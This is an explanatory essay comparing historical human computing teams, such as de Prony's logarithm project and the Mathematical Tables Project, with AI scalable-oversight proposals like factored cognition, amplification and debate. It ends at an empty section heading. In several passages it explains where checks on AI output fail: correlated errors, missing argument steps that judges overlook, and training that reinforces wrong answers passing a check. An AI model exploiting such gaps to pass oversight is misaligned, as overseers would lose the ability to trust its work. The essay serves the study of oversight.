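# Human computing teams as a precedent for overseeing AI by splitting and checking work

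## Human computing teams and the problem of weak overseers

Human computers were people who did calculations for a living by following fixed instructions. Observatories, navies, insurers and armies employed them. Daston (2017) notes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that the word "computer" referred mainly to people until the mid-twentieth century. Many human computers worked in teams. A planner, usually a mathematician, turned a problem into written steps. Workers carried out the steps, someone checked the results, and the office assembled them into a table for print.

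AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for anyone to judge as a whole. The work would be split into pieces small enough for a person to judge. The computing teams operated for almost two centuries, long enough for historians to record where the procedure produced reliable results and where it let errors through.

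### What the tables were for

A mathematical table stores answers in advance, so that a person who needs a logarithm or the position of the moon can look it up. Such tables helped sailors find their longitude. The difference in longitude between two places corresponds to the difference between their local times, so a sailor who knew the time at Greenwich could work out how far east or west the ship was. The angle between the moon and a given star changes steadily and can serve as a clock, but only for someone who knows the Greenwich time predicted for each angle.

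Mary Croarken, a historian of computing, explains in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007) that predicting one such angle took more than four hours. The *Nautical Almanac*, an annual book of tables, cut the navigator's calculation to about 30 minutes. It cost six shillings, while a watch accurate enough to do the same job cost about £200. A single entry in the book could require 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 arithmetical operations, most of them on long numbers in base sixty. In the worst case, one wrong digit produced an error of 60 miles, which could kill a crew approaching land in poor visibility.

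Few navigators could have caught a wrong digit like this. Recalculating the entry would have taken the same four hours, and most sailors lacked the skill. They had to base their trust in the table on how other people had made it.

Gunners similarly depended on tables. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes the US Army's firing tables, which soldiers used to aim under different winds, temperatures and air densities. One trajectory took 30 to 40 hours to calculate by hand.

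### The teams

Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, begins with Halley's comet. In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut and two friends spent nearly five months at a table in the Luxembourg Palace, calculating the comet's orbit step by step. They predicted the date of its closest approach to the sun and were off by 31 days.

Nevil Maskelyne turned this kind of work into a permanent operation. He became Astronomer Royal in 1765, and the *Nautical Almanac* first appeared two years later. Maskelyne paid people across England by the piece to calculate it at home. Many were clergymen or schoolmasters, and Mary Edwards of Ludlow supported two daughters with her earnings from the work after her husband died. Between four and nine people worked on the book at any time, and 35 worked on it in total between 1767 and 1811. Two of them calculated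 each month's tables, and a third, the comparer, looked for differences between their results. Croarken points out that each human computer did the whole calculation. Daston describes how Maskelyne's rules and printed forms set out the work step by step, but he did not give different steps to different people. His network is therefore a good precedent for having several people check work, but a poor one for splitting a calculation among them.

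In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate some 200,000 logarithms, to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He divided the work in what Daston describes as a pyramid, with a few distinguished mathematicians at the top, seven or eight trained analysts below them, and seventy or eighty workers at the base who knew only elementary arithmetic. The workers did their additions and subtractions in duplicate to control for errors. De Prony's tables are weaker evidence about public trust than their fame suggests, because no one published them in full and few people used them.

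The *Almanac* moved into a central London office in 1831. Leslie Comrie arrived there in 1925 and ran it from 1930 to 1936. According to Columbia University Computing History, he found the work being done by "retired Cornish clergymen with long white beards" who used dog-eared books of logarithms. Comrie brought in adding machines and punched-card equipment, and replaced many of the outside workers with lower-paid staff who needed closer supervision. Daston writes that the new methods were at least 20 per cent cheaper but took much more of the supervisor's time to plan.

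The largest team, the Mathematical Tables Project, began in New York in 1938 as unemployment relief funded by the Works Progress Administration, a Depression-era federal agency. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had been keeping books for a hat store, became its mathematical director. At its height the project had a staff of about 450, most of them unskilled, according to *Prehistory*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Grier (1998) observes in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* that earlier offices had mostly relied on well-educated assistants who could work independently. Grier says the project lasted ten years, to about 1948. NIST dates its end to 1946, by which time it had lost its relief funding and was working for the Navy.

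This team most closely resembles the AI proposals because its workers could not have judged the tables they produced. Still, *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, reports that readers found few errors, if any, in the published volumes. Some errors may have gone unnoticed, but the readers calculated for a living and would probably have caught many of them.

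Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had a much smaller group. It grew from about a dozen volunteers in the spring of 1943, many of them married to scientists at the laboratory, to 25 people by the end of the war (Lewis, 2021, *Trinity by the Numbers*). Punched-card machines arrived in April 1944 and took over the largest simulations. In a race that month, the human computers kept up with the machines for two days before tiring. Hand computing continued at Los Alamos until the mid-1950s, when electronic machines were replacing such groups elsewhere too.

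### Judging work that the judge could not do

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data and feedback, not from written instructions. Much of that feedback comes from a person or another model rating answers, and training makes similar answers more or less likely. Once the system is in use, somebody also has to judge its output before acting on it. If the judge cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training will reward both and users will accept both.

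Research on solving this problem is called scalable oversight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the field's aim as enabling weaker but trustworthy overseers to supervise stronger systems; the overseers may be people, smaller models or groups of imperfect evaluators. A weak overseer cannot reliably judge the whole answer but may be able to judge a small part of it. For example, someone who cannot understand a hundred-page proof may still be able to tell whether one line follows from the line before.

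*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to do the checking. Researchers have not shown that splitting the work is enough to solve this problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) treats task decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks whose answers together settle it, as a core strategy for scalable oversight, but finds that empirical validation of the main frameworks is still limited.

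Three proposals matter most for the comparison with human computers.

Factored cognition is the proposal to do hard thinking by splitting it into many small, mostly independent subtasks, each of which a worker can complete with little context. The name comes from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea with human participants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the contributors as people "who don't know the big picture".

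Amplification starts with a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to equally capable assistants, who reply immediately. Each assistant may also have 100 assistants, and so on. In the AI researcher Paul Christiano's version, a model learns to imitate what the whole group produces, and the process repeats with the model's help.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may learn of flaws they would otherwise have missed. Some forms of debate narrow the disagreement until the judge has to rule on only one small step.

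### Split, do, check, recombine

The Los Alamos group shows the common procedure in its simplest form. A scientist submitted a problem, such as the analysis of a set of measurements. A supervisor broke it into simpler components and wrote instructions for each, and several human computers worked on the components at once. The group ran the more significant calculations twice, with a supervisor checking at intermediate points. It then combined the partial results into a complete answer. The workers did not know what the laboratory was for. Lewis notes that the men who ran the punched-card machines eventually learned the purpose of the project, but that nobody told the hand-computing group.

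An example in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* closely resembles the work of a human computing office. A worker has to multiply 351 by 5,019. She asks one assistant for 300 times 5,019 and another for 50 times 5,019, receives 1,505,700 and 250,950, and asks a third to add those two numbers to 5,019. The third assistant replies with the answer, 1,761,669. The example includes splitting, doing and recombining the work, but nobody checks the assistants' figures, a step that took up much of the labour in computing offices. Ought acknowledges that one wrong reply can spoil the final result if the worker who receives it is not careful.

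Debate divides the same tasks differently. The two AI systems produce the answers and attack each other's arguments to pick out the piece that most needs checking. The judge checks that piece, and the verdict on it has to be enough to decide the larger question.

The likeness between the offices and the proposals is an analogy, and no oversight proposal appears to name human computing teams as its model. Ought describes its taxonomy as mostly a review of Christiano's work and explains its mechanisms in programming terms, including recursion, pointers and a universal Turing machine. Authors who mention human computers have done so for other purposes. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) credits the Manhattan Project with popularising the division of mental work into "micro-tasks", but its subject is human assistance for automated cybersecurity systems. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language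 model decoding* (2026) presents human, formal and language-model computation as three successive ages to make a point about what language models can compute.

The computing offices and Ought's procedure may be indirectly connected. Daston argues that breaking calculations into steps for people and machines was a rehearsal for what later became computer programming, and Ought took its vocabulary from programming. That would explain why the two procedures look alike, but not why they should be equally reliable. The success of the computing offices carries over to AI only where the conditions behind it also hold for AI, and four of those conditions are in doubt.

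### Conditions that may not carry over

De Prony's workers could compute correct logarithms by adding and subtracting because they followed a plan that mathematicians had already shown would work. For many questions put to an AI system, no one has such a plan. One of Ought's sample tasks, for example, is to say how to invest $100,000 to achieve the most social good, and no formula exists that a planner could divide among assistants. *Position* (2025), an analysis of how language-model agents scale, sometimes assumes that a suitable way of splitting the problem exists and calls it an "oracle decomposition". The assumption is reasonable for estimating resource use, but it leaves open who supplies the plan. Increasingly, the AI system itself may supply it. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) notes that newer reasoning models can often split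 up and solve tasks on their own. In a computing office, the most expert people wrote the plan and the least expert carried it out, but a weak overseer of AI may have to accept a plan from a more capable system.

Table-makers also had an exact check, a quick test that settles whether an answer is right, or nearly so, without redoing the work. The values of most tabulated functions change smoothly from one entry to the next, so an isolated error breaks the pattern. Another of Ought's sample tasks is to read a book and explain why a character acted as he did. This kind of check doesn't work there, because a wrong explanation can read as smoothly as a right one.

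Duplicate calculation, in which two workers compute the same quantity separately, helps only if they make different mistakes. Blanch found that calculating every number two or even three times was not enough. The Mathematical Association of America's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* recounts that people using the same technique on the same calculation tend to make mistakes in the same places. Correlated errors, which coincide more often than chance would predict, are at least as great a danger with AI, because two runs of one model share any flaws from its training.

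The remaining doubt is that an AI system may be trained on the results of the check. Human computers were not always honest or willing, and Grier mentions that some workers on the Mathematical Tables Project thwarted the computations. But they had learned their arithmetic elsewhere, before any comparer saw their work. When a system learns from the results of the check, training reinforces whatever passes, including wrong answers that the check misses.

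## Splitting a calculation among unskilled workers

The Mathematical Tables Project published logarithms to sixteen decimal places, though most of the people who calculated them could only add. Gertrude Blanch and her planners made this possible by working out the mathematics before the workers began calculating.

### From a function to a worksheet

The planning committee, led by Blanch, first had to find a method for calculating each function. No single journal covered the subject, and the useful results were scattered across astronomy, physics and electrical engineering. According to the MAA, Blanch sent assistants to search the libraries of Columbia, New York University and the United Engineering Society. Some of the planners also had to learn numerical analysis, the study of how to get accurate numbers out of formulas. MacTutor's biography of one planner, *Ida Rhodes*, says that the mathematicians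 who joined in 1940 were highly trained, but none had expertise in this field. Blanch taught it to them with help from British table-makers.

The committee then turned the method into worksheets, which Grier (2017) compares to spreadsheets. The left-hand column usually stated the calculation, and the columns to its right held the results for different starting values. According to NIST, the project's leaders worked out the starting values using a few second-hand adding machines, which most of the workers never used.

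Blanch's committee designed the sheets around what the workers could do. Most workers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) describes the same four groups and explains that few people did division because most recruits did not understand it. Rankin, in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, describes Blanch watching the adders at work and promoting the better trained to subtraction and multiplication. Rankin also suggests that Blanch had learned to divide up labour during 14 years of clerical work, which she ended as an office manager.

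The project split its calculations more finely than the mathematics required. Desk calculators were common by the late 1930s, but most of the work stayed on paper because, as the NSA history explains, a relief programme had to employ as many people as possible. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, likewise says that keeping the human computers usefully busy mattered more than speed. The project is therefore good evidence that workers can contribute with very little knowledge, but poor evidence that splitting work so finely is efficient.

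Accounts differ somewhat on how the worksheets moved. NIST describes workers handing them from one group to another. Grier found no office that ran like an assembly line, and no calculation too large for a single worksheet. In his account, planners left the sheets in a central place and workers chose which to work on. The two accounts can both be true if a sheet sometimes changed hands but always held a complete calculation.

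### Red and black pencils

Many calculations produce negative numbers along the way, and some of the workers did not understand them. Blanch had them write positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red. A sign on the wall told them how to add:

- Black and black make black.
- Red and red make red.
- If one number is black and the other is red, hand the sheet to Group 2.

Suppose the sheet calls for adding 7 and 5. If both are black or both are red, the worker does an ordinary addition and writes 12 in the same colour. The red answer is correct because −7 and −5 make −12.

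If the 7 is black and the 5 is red, the answer is 2 in black. Getting it requires subtracting the smaller number from the larger and using the larger number's colour. The adders had not learned to do this, so the third line of the sign was an instruction to stop and pass the sheet to people who had.

This hand-over was at least as useful as the colours themselves. Unskilled workers are most dangerous when they attempt a step that is beyond them and don't notice. The colours let them recognise such a step without knowing why it was beyond them. Such a rule is possible only if the planner can predict which steps will cause trouble and mark them visibly.

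The workers also did not need to know what problem they were solving. By the winter of 1942 the project was doing military research, some of it secret. According to the MAA, Blanch removed anything that might let the staff guess the problem, including the units, the physical description and the assumptions behind the analysis. The workers could still fill in the sheets because every instruction referred only to numbers already on the page.

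### One entry in the table of logarithms

For the project's 1941 table of natural logarithms, the planners reduced a difficult function to easy steps. The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power to which the constant e (about 2.718) must be raised to give that number. Its most useful property is that it turns multiplication into addition: ln(A × B) = ln A + ln B.

The first two volumes list the logarithms of the whole numbers up to 99,999. The planners could build on the work of Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant who had spent six years calculating natural logarithms to 48 decimal places. His table, published in 1778, covered every whole number up to 2,200, and the primes and some other numbers up to 10,009.

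The project calculated the logarithm of a composite number, which is a product of smaller numbers, by adding the logarithms of its factors. This does not work for a prime, which has no smaller factors. The first prime beyond the end of Wolfram's table is 10,037.

The planners solved this problem by using the numbers on either side of the prime. Multiplying the two neighbours of any number n gives

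(n − 1) × (n + 1) = n² − 1,

which is only slightly less than n². The average of the neighbours' logarithms is therefore only slightly less than ln n. The exact shortfall is half the logarithm of n²/(n² − 1), and a standard series turns it into simple fractions:

ln n = (ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1))/2 + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/(3(2n² − 1)³) + …

For 10,037, the neighbours are 10,036 = 4 × 13 × 193 and 10,038 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 239. Wolfram's table already had the logarithms of 52 (which is 4 × 13) and 42 (which is 2 × 3 × 7), so each neighbour takes only one addition. A worksheet for this entry could have looked like this, with the numbers shown to sixteen places:

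| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy ln 52 | 3.9512437185814274 |
| 2 | Copy ln 193 | 5.2626901889048855 |
| 3 | Add lines 1 and 2 (gives ln 10,036) | 9.2139339074863129 |
| 4 | Copy ln 42 | 3.7376696182833683 |
| 5 | Copy ln 239 | 5.4764635519315107 |
| 6 | Add lines 4 and 5 (gives ln 10,038) | 9.2141331702148790 |
| 7 | Add lines 3 and 6 | 18.4280670777011919 |
| 8 | Halve line 7 | 9.2140335388505959 |
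| 9 | Copy the correction | 0.0000000049632044 |
| 10 | Add lines 8 and 9 (gives ln 10,037) | 9.2140335438138003 |

Four of the ten steps are addition and five are copying. Halving is easy. The correction on line 9 is harder, because someone has to divide 1 by 201,482,737 to get about 4.96 × 10⁻⁹. A planner could do that division separately and give the worker the result.

The worker does not need to know what a logarithm is. The planner has to know a good deal more:

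- The formula must be correct, and it must suit workers who can add.
- The neighbours' logarithms must be available. They always are if the work goes upwards through the numbers. Both neighbours of a large prime are even, so each is twice some smaller number that the workers have already dealt with.
- The series must stop in the right place. For 10,037 the next term is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, far too small to matter, and Roegel confirms that the project used only the first term for primes above 10,009.
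- The workers must carry enough digits. The project calculated to 20 places and printed 16, because small rounding errors build up as people add rounded numbers together.

A planner makes most of these decisions once and the workers apply them thousands of times. There are 8,361 primes between 10,009 and 100,000, so about one entry in twelve needed the correction. Nearly all the other entries, apart from those Wolfram had supplied, needed only addition. The third and fourth volumes, which cover decimal numbers up to 10, were easier still because each entry took one subtraction from a number already on a worksheet. For example, the logarithm of 0.2805 is the logarithm of 2,805 minus four times the logarithm of 10.

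This shortcut also made the starting values important. If Wolfram's logarithm of a prime was wrong, workers who added perfectly would still pass the error on to the multiples of that prime. The project found faults in thirteen of Wolfram's logarithms when it compared them with its own results. Most of the faults were apparently misprints.

### De Prony's three tiers

De Prony had split the work on a similar principle almost 150 years earlier. He found the idea in a second-hand bookshop, where he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. His workers relied on a different piece of mathematics, the method of differences, which builds a whole table by repeated addition. The squares of the whole numbers make a simple example:

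| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |

The first difference is the gap between one square and the next, and the second difference is the gap between successive first differences, which is always 2. Someone who has only the top row can therefore fill in the rest by addition alone. Adding 3 to 1 gives the next square, 4, and adding 2 to 3 gives the next first difference, 5. Logarithms do not follow such a pattern exactly, but over a short stretch they come very close if the table has enough columns of differences.

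In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an 1824 speech, de Prony said that the first section of his pyramid, four or five mathematicians, chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. The second section used the formulas to work out the top row of each sheet. The third filled in the ninety-nine rows below it, with each worker doing 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. The sheets for most of the logarithms had five columns of differences, so each needed nearly 500 operations, and a worker could finish about two a day.

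De Prony put the total at about 2.3 million numbers. At most one per cent came from formulas, and the third section produced the rest by routine.

De Prony also said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". The remark would naturally appeal to a designer of calculating machines such as the mathematician Charles Babbage, who repeated it often. It may be true, since workers who don't understand a procedure have little reason to take shortcuts or try to improve it. But de Prony gave no error counts, and he was praising his own system about thirty years after the event.

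Other details in the speech are doubtful. De Prony recalled finishing the tables in under two years, but Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, dates the work from 1793 to around the middle of 1796. Roegel also cites a 1795 report that credits the project with 600 results a day and 15 human computers, far fewer than the seventy or eighty workers de Prony remembered. The report could describe just one stage of the work.

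Roegel's study also suggests that the workers' task was less simple than it seemed. The workers only had to add and subtract, but he finds that their instructions left much unspecified, and he suspects that de Prony realised this too late. To make the work routine, a planner has to settle questions that a skilled calculator would settle without asking, such as when to round a number.

The top row needed particular care. If the fifth difference in that row is wrong by one unit in its last decimal place, a worker who keeps using it and adds perfectly will get a value on the hundredth line that is wrong by about 71.5 million of those units. Duplicate calculation will not catch this error, because both workers start from the same row. The calculators in the second section therefore had to know how many extra digits to carry.

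### Who did the thinking

Babbage concluded from de Prony's project that a machine could do the third section's work. *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* (De Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016) explains that his difference engine mechanised only that section. Someone still had to supply the first values of the function and its differences. More generally, Babbage argues in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* that dividing mental work lets an employer pay for only as much skill as each process needs.

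Daston thinks that historians who study the origins of artificial intelligence have paid too much attention to the third section. She thinks the middle section matters more because its members broke a complicated formula into thousands of additions and subtractions that other people could do. She calls this skill "analytical intelligence" and argues that it came to dominate large-scale calculation in observatories, insurance companies and government offices from the mid-nineteenth century.

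Daston is persuasive about where the skill lay, though de Prony's own account describes it as more widely shared. De Prony and the first section chose the mathematics, and he designed the sheets. The middle section turned the formulas into starting numbers. All of this work required understanding, and the third section did none of it.

Leslie Comrie's experience at the *Nautical Almanac* gives some idea of how much work this planning took. Before his reforms, a Mr Doaken, who had a master's degree, produced the office's whole table of the moon's transits. These are the moments when the moon crosses the meridian. His instructions were "Do the Moon Transit", and four or five months later he handed over pages ready for the printer.

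Comrie divided the same job among six or seven people, who received perhaps 100 to 120 different sets of instructions. He estimated that preparing work for the machines and their operators now took 20 or 30 per cent of the whole effort. He had to write down for the new staff the steps that Doaken had already known. Two of them needed three months of private lessons each before they could convert positions measured from the sun into ones measured from the earth.

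Comrie had a reason to stress the burden, since he was explaining to the Admiralty why the *Almanac* was a year behind schedule. Some of the extra work came from introducing machines, which needed different methods from those people had learned. Still, his figures suggest that splitting a job can create a lot of work for the person who understands it, even when it saves money overall.

The Mathematical Tables Project in New York had fewer experts per worker than de Prony did. The MAA counts 12 mathematicians for 450 human computers, or about one for every 37, while de Prony had roughly one planner for every six workers. One plan could serve an enormous number of the project's worksheets, and the workers almost never had to decide what to do next.

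Grier's research suggests that this was a condition of success. Most of the calculations that computing offices split up were forms of interpolation, which fills in values between known ones and needs no decisions along the way. He found no good example of an office mass-producing Gaussian elimination, a more involved procedure for solving sets of equations. Offices that used it usually gave it to skilled people who neither needed nor wanted a worksheet. Searching for errors using differences was a common routine that did call for decisions. The less skilled workers did the subtractions, and the planning staff looked at the results and decided what to do.

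The unskilled workers followed a good plan, written by people who understood the whole task. Blanch could have calculated ln 10,037 herself, but she needed other people because there were 100,000 entries. She could divide the work among them because she already knew how to do every part of it.

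## Splitting a question that has no formula

A city choosing between two public transport designs has no formula for finding the better one, so no planner can write a worksheet for the job. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this example to show how people might still split the question.

One person asks assistants which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. The assistant asked about cost splits the question into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Whoever gets construction looks for similar projects elsewhere and works out how this one differs. The answers then go back up, and each person combines the ones they asked for. The person at the top still has to decide how much money the more useful design is worth, which is partly a judgement about values.

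At the Mathematical Tables Project, Gertrude Blanch's committee made the difficult decisions before the workers started. In factored cognition, there may be nobody to do this planning, so the workers have to do it themselves, quickly and without seeing the whole problem. Each worker who receives a question has to decide whether to answer it or split it, which smaller questions would help, and what to conclude from the replies.

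### One question, fifteen minutes

Ought (2018) described a practical version in a talk. Each question has its own workspace, where one person works for perhaps 15 minutes. That person can reply, make notes or ask further questions, and each new question goes to someone else in a new workspace. A budget limits how far the tree of questions can grow. People learn about the rest of the tree only from the question they receive and the replies to the questions they ask.

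Ought wanted to train models to imitate this kind of reasoning, and short, separate workspaces leave a written record of everything one worker passes to another. They also make some ordinary questions awkward, because a worker can't paste in a whole novel to ask why its hero crashed a car. Workers can instead send pointers, references to longer material that the next person opens only where necessary.

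A worker who has no plan for a hard problem can first ask what approach to take, and then ask somebody else to carry it out. If the question about the approach is too hard, workers can split that too. De Prony's middle tier received its formulas from mathematicians who understood the whole project. But here people with 15 minutes each have to come up with a good approach, and somebody with 15 minutes has to recognise that it is good.

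### The amplification loop

If everyone has 100 assistants, the third level of the tree already needs a million people. Amplification replaces the assistants with copies of a model. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and their loop runs as follows:

1. H receives a question and asks a smaller one that would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H reads the reply and asks another question, up to a fixed number.
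3. H combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X so that it gives this answer directly, without splitting anything.
5. H starts on new questions with the improved X.

X starts by answering at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer questions that split into easy ones, X learns those answers too, and the range of questions grows. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H asks questions and combines replies, then helps produce the examples X learns from. If all goes well, X eventually approximates the work of an enormous tree of people, although each round splits questions only once.

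One of the test tasks is like predicting where a particular card ends up after a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way, say, 12 times. H splits this into two questions, where the card is after six shuffles and where a card starting from that position ends up after six more. H can work out two or three shuffles alone by looking up what a single shuffle does. Once X has learned to do the same, H can use X to work out 4 to 7 shuffles, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

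Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. For each task, H had to give 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of the splitting, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples.

In all of these tests, however, H was a program that already contained the right way to split each task, not a person. The researchers acknowledge that their results provide no evidence on whether people can split real problems. As in the computing offices, somebody had already written a good plan. The experiments showed that a model can learn from such a plan even when nobody supplies the final answers.

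In the fourth step of the loop, X learns to answer without the tree, and its method will generally differ from H's. This makes X harder to oversee. Anyone checking a table in New York could look through the worksheet for the line with the mistake. X's direct answer has no worksheet, so an overseer who wants to inspect the parts has to have the question split again.

The loop also depends on the assumption that H and several copies of X do better together than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because organisations often outperform individuals. They add that copies of a model have no office politics, and that one copy can wait for another to finish when a task is hard to do in parallel. Even a small gain is enough, because X can still learn from ten copies that do 10 per cent better than one.

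### People without a plan

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tried splitting work among people in an experiment called relay programming. Volunteers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, each working for ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone new. A participant working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle.

The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Some people inherited ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading them. The longest chain involved 41 people and never reached the answer, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody had time to find.

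One participant remembered making the most progress when the notes contained a self-contained request, such as to write a fast test for prime numbers. Such a request resembles one of Blanch's instructions, because the person who carries it out doesn't need to understand the puzzle. But somebody earlier in the chain had to understand it well enough to make the request.

The relay is weaker evidence against splitting than the score of four out of 40 suggests. It had no proper comparison with people working alone, most volunteers played only a few rounds, and no more than five people worked on 15 of the puzzles. Also, unlike in a tree, everyone in a relay receives the entire problem and has to catch up with it.

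Ought (2020) tested trees directly, using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations that counted against each step. Participants who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true.

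At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step in its tree passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgements on 49 claims.

People who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With two layers of evidence, the combined verdicts were 69 per cent accurate. The procedure accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only ten of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-off for passing a step after seeing the data, and two other cut-offs gave 59 and 55 per cent. The cut-off mattered so much because participants disagreed widely about the same step.

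Ought examined nine false claims that had passed at one setting and found that in eight of them the judges had failed to notice missing evidence. One of the claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that a step in the argument was missing.

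A missing step in an argument is harder to notice than a line that a worker skips on a worksheet. The skipped line leaves a blank that anyone can see, but nobody has a list of the steps the argument should contain.

In the film study, experts who had read the whole review did the splitting for the participants, and they often did it badly. Twelve true claims failed at the same setting, and in eight cases the experts' mistakes contributed substantially. Some reviews were also hard to split. A critic can spend two paragraphs describing scenes in a way that makes a film sound good without writing any one sentence that would work as evidence.

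### A general plan for open-ended work

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a plan that strangers could apply to almost any piece of writing. The system was a Microsoft Word add-in that sent text to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. When workers could edit a paragraph however they liked, roughly 30 per cent of the results were poor. Some workers corrected one obvious mistake and stopped. Others did too much, including one who replaced the word "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row.

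The plan, called Find-Fix-Verify, has different people find problems, fix them and check the fixes. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers mark passages that could be shorter, and the system selects any passage that at least a fifth of them marked. Five other workers rewrite each selected passage. Five more then vote to remove rewrites that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Lazy workers would normally choose the easiest problem to fix, but here they have to work on the passage they are given.

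When Bernstein and colleagues used the plan for proofreading, workers found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of those, even though 28 of the 62 corrections they proposed were ungrammatical. The votes were less reliable for shortening text. Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 were ungrammatical, and the voters removed 19 of those along with 15 that were fine.

Find-Fix-Verify works because people can usually improve one part of a paragraph without touching the rest. It produced errors when the parts depended on each other. For example, one technical sentence described two things in parallel, each with an explanation in brackets. One worker cut a bracketed explanation and another cut a main phrase, so the two halves no longer matched. Each cut might have been reasonable alone, but neither worker could see what the other was doing.

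Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, make the broader criticism that crowdsourcing workflows constrain complex work. A workflow fixes the stages before anyone starts, but people often discover halfway through a complex task that they need different ones.

### Language models as planners

EleutherAI, a research group, also tested split problems on GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, using nested sums such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Given ten examples with only the final answers, GPT-3 got 15 per cent of the simplest problems right. It got 66 per cent right when the examples showed the sum worked out one part at a time. For problems with three levels of nesting, the figures were 2 and 17 per cent.

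In a harder version, GPT-3 had to list the smaller calculations it needed, get their results and combine them. It got 22 per cent of the simplest problems right this way, compared with 3 per cent when it answered directly. On the most complicated problems it got less than 1 per cent right. On word problems with five possible answers it scored close to chance, with or without worked solutions to imitate. EleutherAI suspects the solutions left out the hardest part, getting from the words to the right calculation.

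GPT-3 is long out of date, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The contrast between the tasks is still useful, because splitting the work helped GPT-3 when it had a method to follow but barely helped when it had to find one.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried splitting on more ordinary questions. They gave a model 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For example, to decide whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model splits the question into what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. Separate runs of the model answer these smaller questions without seeing the original question, and a final run uses their answers to choose between yes and no.

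The researchers compared this with methods that kept everything in one run. They also measured how much accuracy each method lost when the question included something misleading, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost to misleading influences |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly, after examples | 79.7% | 10.5 points |
| Reasoning step by step in one run | 86.0% | 11.3 points |
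| Splitting the question within one run | 85.6% | 16.0 points |
| Splitting the question among separate runs | 81.8% | 3.6 points |

Separating the runs lowered accuracy by about four points compared with step-by-step reasoning, probably because each run had less context. But the misleading suggestions did much less damage, because the runs that answered the smaller questions never saw them.

The written steps also reflected more accurately how the model had reached its answer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the steps, the final answer changed about 34 per cent of the time with separate runs and about 10 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. If the answer hardly depends on the steps, an overseer learns little by checking them.

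Blanch kept the purpose of military calculations secret from her workers. With a language model, hiding the main question also prevents a run's answer from being slanted towards a particular conclusion. This protection is incomplete because the run that writes the smaller questions is given the main one and can introduce bias into them. The test also made planning fairly easy. The researchers gave the model examples of good splits and chose two of their four sets of questions partly because those questions were easy to break up.

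People who build systems from many model runs have also borrowed from crowdsourcing. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to describe techniques that designers can use with either crowds or models, such as giving several workers the same task to get more varied responses. A human designer usually writes the plan in these systems.

### Specialists who rule answers out

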